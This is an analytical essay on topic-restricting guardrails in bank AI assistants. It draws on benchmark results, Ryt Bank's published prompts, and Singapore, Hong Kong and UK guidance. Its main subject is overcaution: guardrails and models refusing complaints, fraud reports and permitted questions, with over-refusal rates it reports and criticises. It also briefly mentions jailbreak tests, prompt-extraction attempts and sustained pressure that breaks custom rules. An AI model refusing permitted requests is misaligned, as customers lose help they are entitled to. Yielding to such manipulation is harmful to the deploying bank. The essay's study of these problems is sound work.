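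OpenAI's *Quickstart* advises developers to add a message to the conversation history only after it has passed the checks. This keeps hostile text away from the model on later turns. But if the check blocks the customer's first description of the double charge, the history won't contain it. When the customer then writes, "I just told you what happened!", neither the check nor the assistant has access to the explanation. A bank that follows the advice should save blocked messages somewhere else, to count false blocks and give staff a full record.

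When a check fails to run, for example because of an incorrect model name, the library lets the message through by default. This is better for a bank's customers than the library's stricter mode, because a complaint still reaches the assistant. In the stricter mode, the failure raises an error in the bank's software, and the customer's message may go unanswered unless a developer has planned for this.

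### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

Developers describe a classifier's errors with three measures:

- **Recall** is the share of off-topic messages that the filter stops.
- **Precision** is the share of stopped messages that really are off-topic.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of legitimate messages that the filter stops. For a bank, this is the rate of false blocks.

The following example uses invented figures. A bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 messages in a year, and 2% of them are off-topic. The filter catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly stops 3% of the on-topic ones.

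| Messages | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Off-topic | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Legitimate | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| All | 48,400 | 951,600 | 1,000,000 |

The filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 3%, but its precision is only 39%. Of the 48,400 messages it stopped, 19,000 were off-topic and the rest were legitimate. Legitimate messages outnumber off-topic ones 49 to 1, so blocking 3% of them stops more messages than blocking 95% of the off-topic ones.

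A vendor could also advertise this filter as 97% accurate, since it classifies 969,600 messages correctly, but a filter that stopped nothing would be 98% accurate.

If 10,000 of the legitimate messages are complaints or disputes, and the filter stops them at the same 3% rate, it stops 300 of them. Each of those customers may have told the bank something that started a legal deadline.

If the bank raises the threshold, recall might fall to 85% and the false positive rate to 1%. The filter would then miss 3,000 off-topic requests instead of 1,000, and block 100 complaints and disputes instead of 300. Many banks should prefer the higher threshold, because the assistant's main model may still decline an off-topic request that gets past the filter, but often no later step corrects a wrongly blocked complaint.

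### What developers have measured

Gabriel Chua and colleagues tested their two classifiers on 17,201 synthetic pairs, each made up of a scope description and a message. The classifier that reads both texts together reached 99% precision and 99% recall, and the other reached 99% precision and 95% recall. Instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic questions, without a separate classifier, gave 94% precision and 97% recall. A much cruder method, which applied a fixed cut-off to the similarity between the message and the scope description, caught only 42% of off-topic messages.

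These precision figures don't apply directly to a bank, because about half of the synthetic messages were off-topic. With that split, 99% precision and 99% recall imply a false positive rate of about 1%. If only 2% of messages were off-topic, the same classifier would have a precision of about 67%, so about a third of the messages it blocked would be on-topic. Because the published figures are rounded, that precision could be anywhere from 57% to 80%. For the instructed GPT-4o, the implied false positive rate is about 6%, and its precision would fall to about 24% if 2% of messages were off-topic.

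The scores can have the same problem. Chua's team found that the better classifier was well calibrated on the synthetic data, meaning that about 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 were off-topic. If 2% of all messages were off-topic instead of half, and nothing else changed, only about 7.5% of the messages with that score would be off-topic. If a bank copied a threshold of 0.8 from the test data, most of the messages it blocked with scores close to 0.8 would be legitimate.

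Real customers also write differently from GPT-4o. Chua's team acknowledged that synthetic data can carry the style of the model that wrote them, and that their experiments were mainly in English. They also tested the classifiers on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts by other researchers, to see whether they could detect attempts to misuse a model. The classifier that did best on the synthetic data fell to 76% precision and 68% recall. These figures are a reason to distrust the 99%, though they don't predict a bank's error rate, because detecting misuse is a different task from recognising an unusual banking question.

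OpenAI's documentation gives no error rates for its off-topic check, but it does for a related check that looks for actions the user never asked for. OpenAI reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the related check caught 99.8% of the bad cases using GPT-5 and none using the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. If the off-topic check varies as much, a bank cannot judge its accuracy without knowing which model runs it.

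The 2026 guide tests the off-topic check on 21 messages. The check stopped all 12 messages labelled off-topic and none of the other nine. Nine messages are too few to show that false blocks are rare. A check that wrongly stopped a quarter of legitimate messages would still let all nine through about 8% of the time.

The labels are debatable too. The test set counts "Please send the report to john.smith@acme.com" as off-topic, although it would be a normal request at a private equity firm. A perfect score means that the check's results matched the judgment of whoever wrote the labels.

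The guide also reports a test in which the assistant withstood all 33 simulated attacks, but a guardrail that refused every message would have done equally well. OpenAI has a tool that lets developers measure precision and recall on their own labelled messages, and a bank would learn more from using it than from any of the published figures.

### OffTopicEval and its banking assistant

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, September 2025), the most detailed public comparison of models, tested 20 models with downloadable weights and six closed ones. Each model was instructed to act as one of 21 specialised assistants and had to determine which requests to refuse without a separate classifier.

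Lei's team took 3,351 short off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and algebra. They also had a model reword each question so that it looked like part of the assistant's normal work but kept the same answer. For the in-scope test, GPT-5 wrote 50 multiple-choice questions per assistant, and three people checked that each question was in scope.

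One of the assistants, BankHelper, answers general questions about balances, card activation and bank services. It may not move money or give financial advice, and it must redirect disputes, loan applications and wire transfers to the bank's official channels. Its fixed reply to out-of-scope requests lists only what BankHelper can help with and gives no telephone number or other way to reach staff. A customer with a dispute therefore learns where to go only if the model redirects the dispute instead of treating it as out of scope.

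The table gives the error rates of some of the models in English, averaged over all 21 assistants.

| Model | Refused in-scope questions | Answered plain off-topic questions | Answered reworded off-topic questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
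| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

Lei and colleagues combine acceptance of in-scope questions and refusal of out-of-scope ones into one score, on which Claude Opus 4.1 (97.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (97.1) are almost level. For a bank, the two are very different, because Gemini refused about 55 of the 1,050 in-scope questions and Claude refused two. Claude answered more of the out-of-scope exam questions, but helping a customer with algebra does a bank little harm.

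Mistral had a higher combined score than the other two open models in the table, although it refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer.

The few published figures for BankHelper alone come from a side experiment with three small models and a few dozen in-scope questions. Phi-4 refused 6% of those questions, Qwen-3 (4B) 3% and Ministral (8B) 20%. The same models answered 5%, 50% and 30% of the plain off-topic questions, respectively.

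These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the large developers have since replaced them. No comparable results for the leading models of 2026 appear to be public. The gap between the best and worst models in the table suggests that newer ones probably do better, but GPT-5's results show that a strong model can still perform unevenly.

### How far prompting helped

Lei's team tried adding a reminder after each user's message. One version told the model to go back to its instructions before deciding whether to answer. With this reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of the reworded questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of the in-scope ones. GPT-5 refused about three-quarters of the reworded questions instead of 63%, with almost no increase in false refusals.

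The same reminder made other models refuse almost indiscriminately. Gemma-3 (27B) accepted 37% of in-scope questions, down from 74%. Mistral accepted only 19% of in-scope questions in Hindi. With one of the two reminders, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused every plain off-topic question but also 43% of in-scope ones.

Longer instructions also made some models refuse more in-scope questions. Mistral refused 9% of them when it received only the opening paragraph of its instructions, and 28% when it received all eight paragraphs, including the prohibitions and the defences against manipulation. Lei's team concluded that instruction length had little effect on in-scope questions, which fits the results for Llama-3.3 but not for Mistral. A bank that adds a prohibition after every embarrassing reply may raise its rate of false blocks each time.

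Training the models to tell the difference did not work either. After brief training on 2,000 examples, Qwen-3 (4B) refused only 3% of plain off-topic questions, down from 60%. Gabriel Chua's team got much better results by training a separate classifier that only judged relevance.

Researchers can also use activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it reads a message. On BankHelper, it raised Qwen-3 (4B)'s refusal of plain off-topic questions from 50% to 70%, but also raised its false refusals from about 3% to about 9%. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applied a related method to models that read both images and text, and reported a better balance between refusal and over-refusal than the alternatives it tested, but it does not cover banking.

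Earlier turns in a conversation can also weaken a topic restriction. Gemma and Mistral, acting as BankHelper, switched from refusing an off-topic question to answering it in roughly 3% to 6% of cases when ordinary questions came first. In a test with a personnel assistant, Llama-3.3 refused almost 100% of plain off-topic questions, but 53% after it had accepted a disguised one.

Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, suggest that models break custom rules mainly under deliberate attack. They gave six models rules written for businesses in 30 industries. The models broke a rule in less than 4% of single exchanges and in 0.1% to 7.9% of ordinary longer conversations. Attackers who applied sustained pressure got them to break between 25% and 84% of the rules. Few customers with a missing refund apply that kind of pressure, so a bank that responds to such attacks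 by making its guardrail stricter for everyone will mostly inconvenience people who were not attacking it.

### Messages that are hard to judge

The message about the double charge and the chief executive's bonus is hard to classify because each part needs its own verdict, and OpenAI's check returns only one for the whole message. BankHelper's instructions require the model to discard off-topic requests that come with banking questions. Here, the model could discard the remark about the bonus, which is the clearest sign that the message is a complaint. Lei's team did not test the instruction on mixed messages from customers.

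Angry customers often write more about the bank than about the transaction. "You useless lot, three weeks and still nothing" doesn't mention a product, payment or problem, so an off-topic classifier may reject it. The policy in OpenAI's guide also screens messages for harassment and violence before they reach the assistant, which could block a furious complaint that the off-topic check would have passed. Neither OpenAI nor the academic tests give a separate error rate for angry messages.

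A message written in slang can lack the words that a classifier might rely on. "Skint till Friday and you've had me twice" reports the same problem as the double-charge message but contains neither "charge" nor "money". A large language model will probably interpret it correctly. A small classifier trained on text written by GPT-4o may not, and Chua's results don't show how such a classifier handles informal writing.

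The closest evidence on customers with limited English is OffTopicEval's comparison between languages. Qwen-3 (30B) refused 15% of in-scope questions in English, 23% in Chinese and 29% in Hindi. GPT-OSS (120B) refused less than 2% in all three, so the problem isn't inevitable. But OffTopicEval tested complete questions in each language, not broken English such as "bank take money two time, no good". Banks with many customers who write this way would need to collect their own examples.

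Victims' reports can share most of their words with requests for help with wrongdoing, as in "How did someone open a card in my name?" and "How do I open a card in someone's name?" BankHelper's instructions forbid the subject of hacking but permit freezing a lost card, and "someone hacked my account, freeze my card" involves both. A customer reporting fraud may also paste in a card number, which a check for personal data could block. In OpenAI's demonstration, such a check blocked a message containing a social security number. None of these tests measured how often fraud victims' reports get blocked.

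### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these tests shows whether the wrongly blocked messages include ones that trigger a bank's duties. The in-scope items in OffTopicEval are multiple-choice questions about an assistant's permitted work, unlike real complaints to a bank. Chua's team did not break down errors by message type, and OpenAI's nine legitimate messages concern private equity. Varshney's team counted broken rules rather than unnecessary refusals.

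An overall false positive rate can hide errors on complaints, just as it can hide errors on one group of customers. In the invented example, suppose the filter still stopped 3% of ordinary questions about balances and cards but 10% of complaints and disputes, because those are longer, angrier and more often mixed with other remarks. It would then stop 1,000 of these instead of 300, but the overall rate would rise only from 3% to 3.07%, which is too small a change for a bank to notice on a dashboard.

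A bank can exclude disputes from its assistant's scope. When a customer then reports a double charge, an off-topic benchmark can count a refusal as correct, even if the reply doesn't tell the customer where else to get help.

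## Guardrails in use: Ryt Bank and the Singapore banks' handbook

Banks seldom publish the instructions that restrict their assistants, but the developers at Ryt Bank, a Malaysian digital bank, have done so. *Banking Done Right*, an October 2025 paper by Chua and colleagues, includes the prompt templates for the assistant's four main components, so outsiders can read what its guardrail is supposed to block. Banks and regulators in Singapore and Hong Kong have published guidance on the same kind of guardrail. All of these publications cover wrong answers much more fully than they cover customers whom a guardrail wrongly turns away.

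### How Ryt Bank's assistant handles a message

Every message goes to the guardrail, then the intent classifier, then a component that answers a question or prepares a payment. All of them run on one in-house language model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each component has its own prompt and a small add-on trained for its task.

The guardrail labels the message safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the guardrail identifies the category of violation and writes the reply itself, and no later component receives the message.

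The intent classifier assigns each safe message to one of six categories: payments, past transactions, account details, spending insights, general questions about the bank, and chat, which covers small talk and anything off-topic. If the customer's purpose is unclear, the classifier can ask for clarification. Several components therefore handle topic restriction. The guardrail blocks harmful or sensitive subjects, the classifier labels a question about football as chat, and the question-answering component is instructed to decline anything outside banking and finance.

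That last component first rewrites a vague question as a complete one. In the paper's example, a customer asks about saving favourite payees, then asks "How many can I save?", and the component adds the missing words. Next, it searches the bank's support documents and writes an answer from what it finds. If it is unsure, it should send the customer to the app or to the Help & Support Center.

For a payment, the model extracts the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference, and prompts the customer for any missing details. Fixed code then runs the checks. A validator checks, for instance, that the amount is above zero and the recipient's bank exists, and the bank's payment gateway checks the balance, transfer limits and signs of money laundering. Chua and colleagues use the term "deterministic guardrails" in their abstract. The term fits these checks, but the component they call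 Guardrails is a language model and can misjudge a message.

Finally, the customer sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit it. Malaysian rules require an explicit action for every transfer. They also require a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint, when a transfer to a person exceeds 250 ringgit (RM250) or takes the day's total above that amount. A customer who sends RM100 to each of three friends needs the extra step for the third. For shops, the limit applies to each payment separately, so three RM100 payments need only a simple confirmation each.

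This design protects well against a model that misreads a payment, because the customer can catch the mistake before any money moves. There is no similar check on a wrongful refusal, since the customer sees only the reply and nobody at the bank has to approve it.

When a session ends, the system discards the customer's messages and the model's decisions. This protects privacy, but it would also erase any complaint the guardrail had blocked, unless the bank kept a copy elsewhere. The developers mention an audit trail and production logs, so the bank evidently keeps some records, but they do not say whether these include the text of blocked messages.

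### What the developers measured, and what the regulator approved

Chua and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 conversations, some with up to ten earlier turns, which a language model drafted and banking experts corrected. They compared the in-house model with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on accuracy, speed, cost, language and what they call risk tolerance, which the bank's risk and compliance experts rated. They report normalised scores between 0 and 1 and conclude that the in-house model did well overall. They do not separate the results by type of message, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the system handles complaints worse than transfers.

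In live use, the assistant had more than 50,000 users and processed about 80,000 transactions a month. It made false statements in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly when answering general questions. The bank tolerates a rate of at most 2% for general questions and 0.5% for payments.

The developers call this the first regulator-approved deployment anywhere of conversational AI as a bank's main interface. They support this with a footnote stating that Malaysia's central bank and Ministry of Finance have licensed Ryt Bank. A licence allows a company to run a bank. The central bank may well have examined the assistant too, but the developers cite no separate approval of its prompts or error rates. Nor does the licence show that anyone outside the bank checked how often the guardrail blocks legitimate messages.

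### Three messages and the published prompt

The guardrail prompt lists eight categories to block. Some, such as violent crime, are easy to accept, but others cover subjects that customers have to raise with their bank. Applying the prompt's wording to three invented messages shows where it is ambiguous. Because this is only a reading of a template, it cannot show that Ryt Bank has ever blocked such a message.

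Suppose a fraud victim writes, "A man tricked me into sending him RM900 and now he's threatening me." The prompt's category of non-violent crimes covers fraud, theft and threats, and doesn't distinguish between people who commit these acts and people who suffer them. A capable model would probably tell them apart, because the general instruction is to block messages that are "unsafe, unauthorized, or policy-violating", and the victim hasn't violated any policy.

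If the message passes, it goes to a classifier that has no category for fraud reports. The classifier might label it as a query about past transactions, a general question, or even a payment, since it mentions sending RM900. If it is labelled a general question, the assistant could return correct instructions for contacting the fraud team. But none of the printed prompts includes an instruction to freeze the account or alert staff, so the victim would still have to contact the team while the money was moving.

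The guardrail's privacy category covers "Any request for confidential or non-public personal data". Read literally, this would block a customer who asks "What's my account number?", even though the intent classifier has a category for questions about the customer's own account number and balance. The live guardrail presumably does not apply the rule this way, because customers would have noticed at once. "Send me everything you hold about me" is a less common request, and its breadth makes it look more like an attack, but many countries' data protection laws give customers a right to make it.

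An angry complaint might read, "You bloody thieves charged me twice. Stop giving me canned replies and sort it out." The hate category includes profanity, and "thieves" could suggest theft or defamation. The demand for better replies could also be blocked, because the prompt groups attempts to "alter tone or length" with attempts to extract the assistant's instructions. The customer who asked about the double charge and the chief executive's bonus was more polite, but executive pay could count as a controversial topic, which is also blocked.

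The classifier has no category for complaints or for requests to speak to staff either. A complaint that contains no question could therefore be classified as chat, the same category as jokes and football.

A customer may also struggle to find out why they were blocked, because the guardrail must write its refusal without revealing the bank's internal policies. This is a reasonable defense against attackers, but a fraud victim will not learn which word caused the refusal. Unlike the prompt for general questions, the guardrail's prompt does not mention the Help & Support Center.

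Chua and colleagues report no results for victims' reports, customers' requests for their own data or angry complaints. Their two printed examples of the guardrail are a request for the system's instructions and a question about making a bomb, both correctly blocked. They argue, plausibly, that a guardrail built on a language model produces fewer false positives than fixed rules, but they don't report a false positive rate.

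The live system probably does better than the template suggests, because the developers trained the guardrail on labelled examples, which may include messages from victims and furious customers, and they may have changed the prompt since 2025. Customers can also look for help outside the chat. However, the developers say they can respond within hours to a newly reported trick for manipulating the assistant, for example by adding a phrase to a blocklist, but they describe no equally quick way to respond to a report that the guardrail has turned away a genuine customer. Each added phrase might also block a few more genuine customers.

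### The Singapore banks' handbook

The developers of one assistant can hardly be blamed for omitting a measure that nobody asked them to publish, but industry guidance could include such a request. A committee on data management produced the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), with a working group that included ten banks, among them DBS, OCBC and UOB. The cover is dated May 2025, but the association published the handbook on March 24, 2026, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's note *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published for Singapore Financial*.

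The committee groups its recommendations into nine kinds of guardrail, from staff training to filters on messages and replies, with no separate list for customer-facing assistants. It advises banks to choose controls according to risk, and says a complex or client-facing system may need all nine. The two worked examples cover summarising documents and writing computer code. The Association of Banks in Singapore also places chatbots under knowledge management, which it describes mainly as a way to find information within an organisation. Banks have to work out for themselves how the controls apply to customer problems such as a missing refund.

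The most relevant control for off-topic requests is a tool that screens each message before it reaches the main model. The tool may reject the message, remove or replace undesirable terms, or have another model rephrase it. In the example on summaries, the committee suggests automatically rejecting irrelevant requests where the risk justifies it. In the example on code, the system should notify users that a request is outside its purpose.

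Replacing or rephrasing a message has an advantage over refusing it, because the guardrail could remove the swear words from a complaint and still pass it to the assistant. The bank would need to keep the original wording for staff, however, since anger can signal a complaint. The committee does not discuss this.

The handbook's provisions on human involvement mostly concern what the AI has already produced. Staff should review samples of the output, or all of it where the risk is high. An AI that directs someone to a form may need only periodic checks, while one that approves a reimbursement may need full supervision. Banks should also have a process for escalating doubtful outputs to experts, who may contact the affected user to correct a mistake. If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the bank can switch to manual processes or to an older model.

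These controls are useful, and the correction of past mistakes probably goes further than many banks' policies do. But they start only after a suspicious output. When a filter rejects a dispute before the main model has read it, the only output is a polite refusal, which a reviewer looking for false or offensive text would pass. The committee's recommendations do not include letting customers ask for a member of staff at any point.

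The committee recommends red teaming before launch and periodically afterwards, with testers deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. They should also try unusual inputs. The committee suggests looking for harmful things the system might say, including privacy breaches, biased or hateful content, copyright violations and misleading information. Testers could use the same method to look for complaints that the guardrail rejects, by writing them in slang, in anger or in broken English.

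The committee comes closest to recognising customers whose questions are refused when it names "inadequate feedback and recourse mechanisms" as a risk. By this it means that people affected by harmful or biased outputs have no way to give feedback or seek redress. A refusal that leaves a fraud victim without help is arguably a harmful output. However, the corresponding control lets users rate the accuracy and relevance of the AI's answers, and a refusal such as "I can only help with banking questions" may be accurate even when it leaves the victim without help.

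The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, supported the handbook but did not turn it into regulation. MAS belonged to the group that started the work in January 2024, and the committee took the handbook's risks from a list MAS had published. In a foreword, MAS official Vincent Loy called the handbook an "industry self-help effort" and encouraged firms to follow it. The association describes it as a guideline and leaves banks responsible for how they use AI. When the handbook appeared, MAS was still reviewing comments on its own proposed guidelines for AI risk management.

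### Hong Kong's opt-out

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has dealt more directly with customers who do not want to use an assistant. Its circular of August 19, 2024, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, covers customer-facing uses. The HKMA expects banks to define the scope of these systems clearly, so that nobody uses them in unintended areas, and to tell customers that they are using generative AI and what its limitations are.

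In the early stage of deployment, banks should, "as far as practicable", let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene in its decisions. If a bank cannot offer an opt-out, it should give customers a way to have the AI's decisions reviewed. It may also use other measures with the same effect as an opt-out.

The opt-out is more useful than the review for a customer blocked by a topical guardrail, because they can leave the assistant without proving that it made a mistake. A review requires a decision to complain about, and a bank could argue that declining to discuss a subject isn't one. But the opt-out, like a typed request for staff, is useless if the guardrail rejects it as off-topic.

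The HKMA's circular also has considerable limits. The HKMA did not say when the early stage ends, and "as far as practicable" gives a bank with few staff some room to refuse. Customers who opt out of generative AI may still not reach a person, because the bank could give them an old menu-driven chatbot instead. Shen, reporting on the circular in the *South China Morning Post*, described Hong Kong's guidelines as non-binding. Californian customers will have a firmer right from January 2027, with a time limit and penalties.

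The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes trials in which ten banks and four technology partners worked on 15 uses of generative AI. It reports on a website chatbot whose prompt sets precise conditions for declining a question as out of scope. It also prints a sample refusal for questions that the bank's documents don't answer, in which the assistant apologises, says that it cannot find the information and gives the telephone number for customer service. This is a small improvement on the academic tests, where BankHelper's fixed reply didn't direct customers to any other help.

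Some of the techniques in the HKMA's report could affect vulnerable customers. To reduce bias, a filter might rewrite "Is this product suitable for an elderly retiree?" as a question about someone with a fixed income and a low tolerance for risk. This stops the model from making assumptions about age, but it adds an assumption about risk and removes a word that might have led staff to offer extra care. In its 2024 circular, the HKMA had encouraged banks to use AI to identify customers who need more protection.

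Another bank split complex questions in its chatbot's training data into single-purpose ones, which probably makes the data cleaner. Customers who are short of money and angry about a charge still put everything in one message, so the bank should also test the chatbot on unsplit messages.

More recently, the HKMA introduced a framework for banks' use of AI based on accountability, resilience and trust (Compliance Week, *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI*, October 2026). It has also issued a discussion paper on AI agents. Lai's *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's approach, though smaller banks could find it hard to govern their models. In Contestability's response to the discussion paper, *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, Kerry Thornhill proposes a test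 of whether customers can really challenge a decision and applies it to a loan application. A rejected applicant knows there is a decision to challenge, but a customer whose dispute never got past the guardrail may think that the bank simply doesn't handle disputes in chat.

### Wrong answers get a number

The Singapore committee, the HKMA and Ryt Bank's developers all give less weight to wrongly blocking a customer than to giving a wrong answer. This is clearest in what they measure. Ryt Bank has limits for false statements but has published none for false blocks. The Singapore committee recommends measuring accuracy, bias, toxicity and other undesirable behaviour, which could include wrongful refusals, though the committee does not name them. The HKMA suggests three example measures for a chatbot: the share of answers that agree with the bank's documents, the rate of invented information,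 and the response time. A chatbot could do well on the last two by refusing every question.

Banks that rely on such measures may make their guardrails too strict. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 general questions and gives false answers to 300 of them, or 3%, which is above Ryt Bank's limit of 2%. The bank tightens the guardrail, which now blocks 1,500 questions, including 150 that would have received false answers. The assistant now gives 150 false answers out of 8,500, or about 1.8%, which is within the limit. But 1,350 customers who would have received a correct answer now get a refusal, and the bank's results don't include these refusals.

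The omission is understandable. False statements were the new danger when banks started using language models, and a bank can check an answer against its own documents, but somebody has to read what the customer wrote to find a false block. Banks in Singapore and Hong Kong also have other duties towards customers who complain, which may have seemed sufficient when the AI guidance was written. But guardrail designers are more likely to work from that guidance than from the complaints manual, and they will design for the measures it contains.

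The HKMA's report contains most of what a bank would need to correct this. It explains how to count false positives, and one of its example lists of message categories includes complaints, which Ryt Bank's list lacks. It also describes a bank that used AI to decide whether information found in money laundering checks referred to the right person or company. The model was unreliable on unclear cases, so the bank had it pass those to compliance staff, whose decisions helped to improve it. A topical guardrail could likewise pass messages it cannot confidently classify to staff, so that the customer would reach a person instead of being refused.

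## Financial advice as a forbidden topic

In the UK, a bank that recommends a fund without the right permission breaks the rules, even if the fund does well. A ban on financial advice therefore has a stronger legal basis than any other topic restriction. Bans on discussing football or politics, for example, are the bank's choice. But the legal meaning of advice is narrow, and a guardrail that applies the everyday meaning will also block questions about fees, savings rates and debt that the bank is free to answer.

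### Where advice begins

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a firm needs permission for each regulated activity, including advising on investments. If an authorised bank advises without that permission, the FCA can take action against it, and some customers who lose money can sue. Many large banks have permission, but their advisers must ask about the customer's finances, aims, knowledge and experience, and may recommend only what is suitable. The bank's permission does not make it lawful for an AI assistant to recommend a fund without these checks.

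For most authorised firms, regulated investment advice means a personal recommendation. This is a recommendation to buy, sell or keep a particular investment, which the firm either presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. Information consists of facts. Guidance is a looser term for help that explains the options or suggests what to consider without making a personal recommendation.

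Suppose a customer has £20,000 in a savings account and wonders whether to invest it. The customer could ask in at least three ways:

| The customer writes | A natural reply | What the reply is |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the difference between a cash ISA and a stocks and shares ISA?" | Both are tax-free accounts, but one holds cash and the other holds investments, which can lose value. | Information |
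| "I've got £20,000 saved. What should I think about before investing it?" | How soon you'll need the money, whether you have expensive debts, and how much you could afford to lose. | Guidance |
| "I've got £20,000 saved. Which of your funds should I put it in?" | Our Balanced Fund would suit you. | Personal recommendation |

The law applies to the reply, however, and the customer's wording only makes some replies more likely. The assistant can answer the third question lawfully by explaining how the funds differ and how to see an adviser. It can break the rules when answering the first if it adds that a particular fund would be right for this customer. Enforcing the restriction therefore requires checking the draft reply as well as filtering the customer's message. Adding "this is not financial advice" doesn't help much if the rest of the reply tells the customer which fund to buy.

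The rules on investment advice cover products such as shares, bonds, funds and personal pensions, but not ordinary savings accounts. Firms need other permissions to recommend a particular mortgage or insurance policy, or to advise borrowers on how to deal with particular debts (debt counselling).

### What targeted support allows

The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) reports that only 9% of adults received regulated advice on investments, pensions or retirement in the year to May 2024. The FCA also acknowledges that firms are wary of offering specific help in case it counts as advice. Its answer is targeted support, a new regulated activity that lets firms recommend investments to groups of similar customers without assessing each person in full.

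A firm identifies in advance a need that some of its customers share, and defines a group, or "segment", by the characteristics that include or exclude people. It then prepares a "ready-made suggestion" suitable for people in that group. The firm can suggest a particular product, a change to one the customer already has, or doing nothing.

For example, a bank might define a group of customers who have more than £15,000 in cash, including an emergency reserve, will not need the money beyond that reserve for at least five years, and accept some risk. It might exclude anyone behind on a loan. Its ready-made suggestion to this group could be to move part of the money into the bank's diversified fund. The customer with £20,000 may fit this description. But if the customer adds, "I'll need most of it for a house deposit next spring," the bank must not make the suggestion, because the FCA forbids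 firms to proceed when they know, or reasonably ought to know, of a sign that the suggestion may be unsuitable for that person.

The group must be specific enough for one suggestion to suit its members, but not so detailed that the firm is in effect considering each person's circumstances comprehensively. Firms can make assumptions to ask fewer questions, but not about anything that determines whether the suggestion is suitable. In the example, the bank could not assume that customers will leave their money invested for five years.

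Firms must label the service as targeted support and tell customers which characteristics put them in the group. They must also say that they designed the suggestion for the group, and disclose any limits on the products they considered, such as including only their own. *FCA's guidance on targeted support in consumer segment design*, a note by the law firm TLT, explains that the FCA has since published examples of good and poor group design, which the Financial Ombudsman Service will rely on when considering complaints.

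The FCA made the final rules for targeted support in February 2026, and the regime began on April 6. Banks and building societies need a specific permission to take part. Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* reports that firms also need at least £500,000 of regulatory capital, a small sum for a bank.

Targeted support covers only investment products and pensions, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out. It therefore gives a bank no new freedom to recommend a mortgage or tell a customer which debt to pay first. Under the regime, a firm can suggest an annuity, which converts a pension into a regular income, and recommend features for it, but it cannot recommend a particular annuity or give a quotation. It also cannot suggest combining several pensions or buying high-risk investments whose marketing the FCA restricts.

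### Whether an assistant can deliver it

A bank with permission to offer targeted support can apparently deliver it through an AI assistant. When the FCA asked whether its proposals could accommodate new technology, eight respondents saw a tension between AI, which can personalise every reply, and a regime built on groups of consumers. The FCA replied that it was comfortable with the design and encouraged firms to discuss their use of AI with it.

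A bank can manage this tension by limiting what the model does. The model could ask the questions and interpret the customer's answers, fixed code could match the customer to a group, and the assistant could then show the suggestion that staff had approved for that group. If the model wrote its own suggestion based on all the information it had about the customer, that would probably be individual advice.

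The rule on volunteered information is harder to follow in a chat than in an online form. Twelve respondents told the FCA that firms would struggle to take account of such information, and fourteen thought the rule could lead firms to offer targeted support only through digital journeys. A form with fixed questions gives customers little chance to volunteer anything, but in a chat they can mention a divorce, a redundancy or a gambling problem at any point. A topical guardrail that removes such remarks as irrelevant could discard information that gave the bank a reason not to make the suggestion. The bank would then struggle to argue that it could not have known, since the customer had typed the information into its own app.

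The FCA names NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows among the first participants in its AI Live Testing programme. The applications being tested include financial advice, but the FCA does not say which firm is testing which application, so the list is not evidence that any bank's assistant delivers targeted support yet.

### What the law forbids and what banks block

The following table separates requests that call for a regulated permission from those that a bank might block only out of caution.

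| The customer writes | Permission needed to answer |
|---|---|
| "Which of your funds is right for me?" | Investment advice, or targeted support if the bank has a suggestion for the customer's group |
| "Which of your mortgages should I take?" | Mortgage advice |
| "Should I pay off my store card or my car loan first?" | Usually debt counselling, if other firms are the lenders |
| "Why did you charge me £12?" | None |
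| "Which of your savings accounts pays most if I can lock the money away for a year?" | None |
| "I can't pay my bills. Who can help me?" | None, if the assistant directs the customer to free debt help |

A guardrail could easily block all six questions. "Which", "should I" and "help me" often appear in requests for advice, and an instruction such as "never give financial advice" leaves the phrase open to the model's interpretation. The FCA's remark about wary firms concerns customer help in general and doesn't include a figure for how often banks' assistants refuse questions like the last three.

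Refusing to explain a fee is the hardest of these refusals to defend. The customer is asking about something the bank has already done, and banks are expected under the Consumer Duty to give customers information they can understand.

Comparing the bank's own savings accounts requires more care, because the assistant might favour the account that earns the bank most. The comparison has to be fair, but it can be as simple as sorting the accounts by interest rate and stating the conditions. Refusing to compare the accounts costs customers money. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, puts the amount in low-interest accounts at £300 billion. An extra percentage point of interest on that sum would earn savers £3 billion a year.

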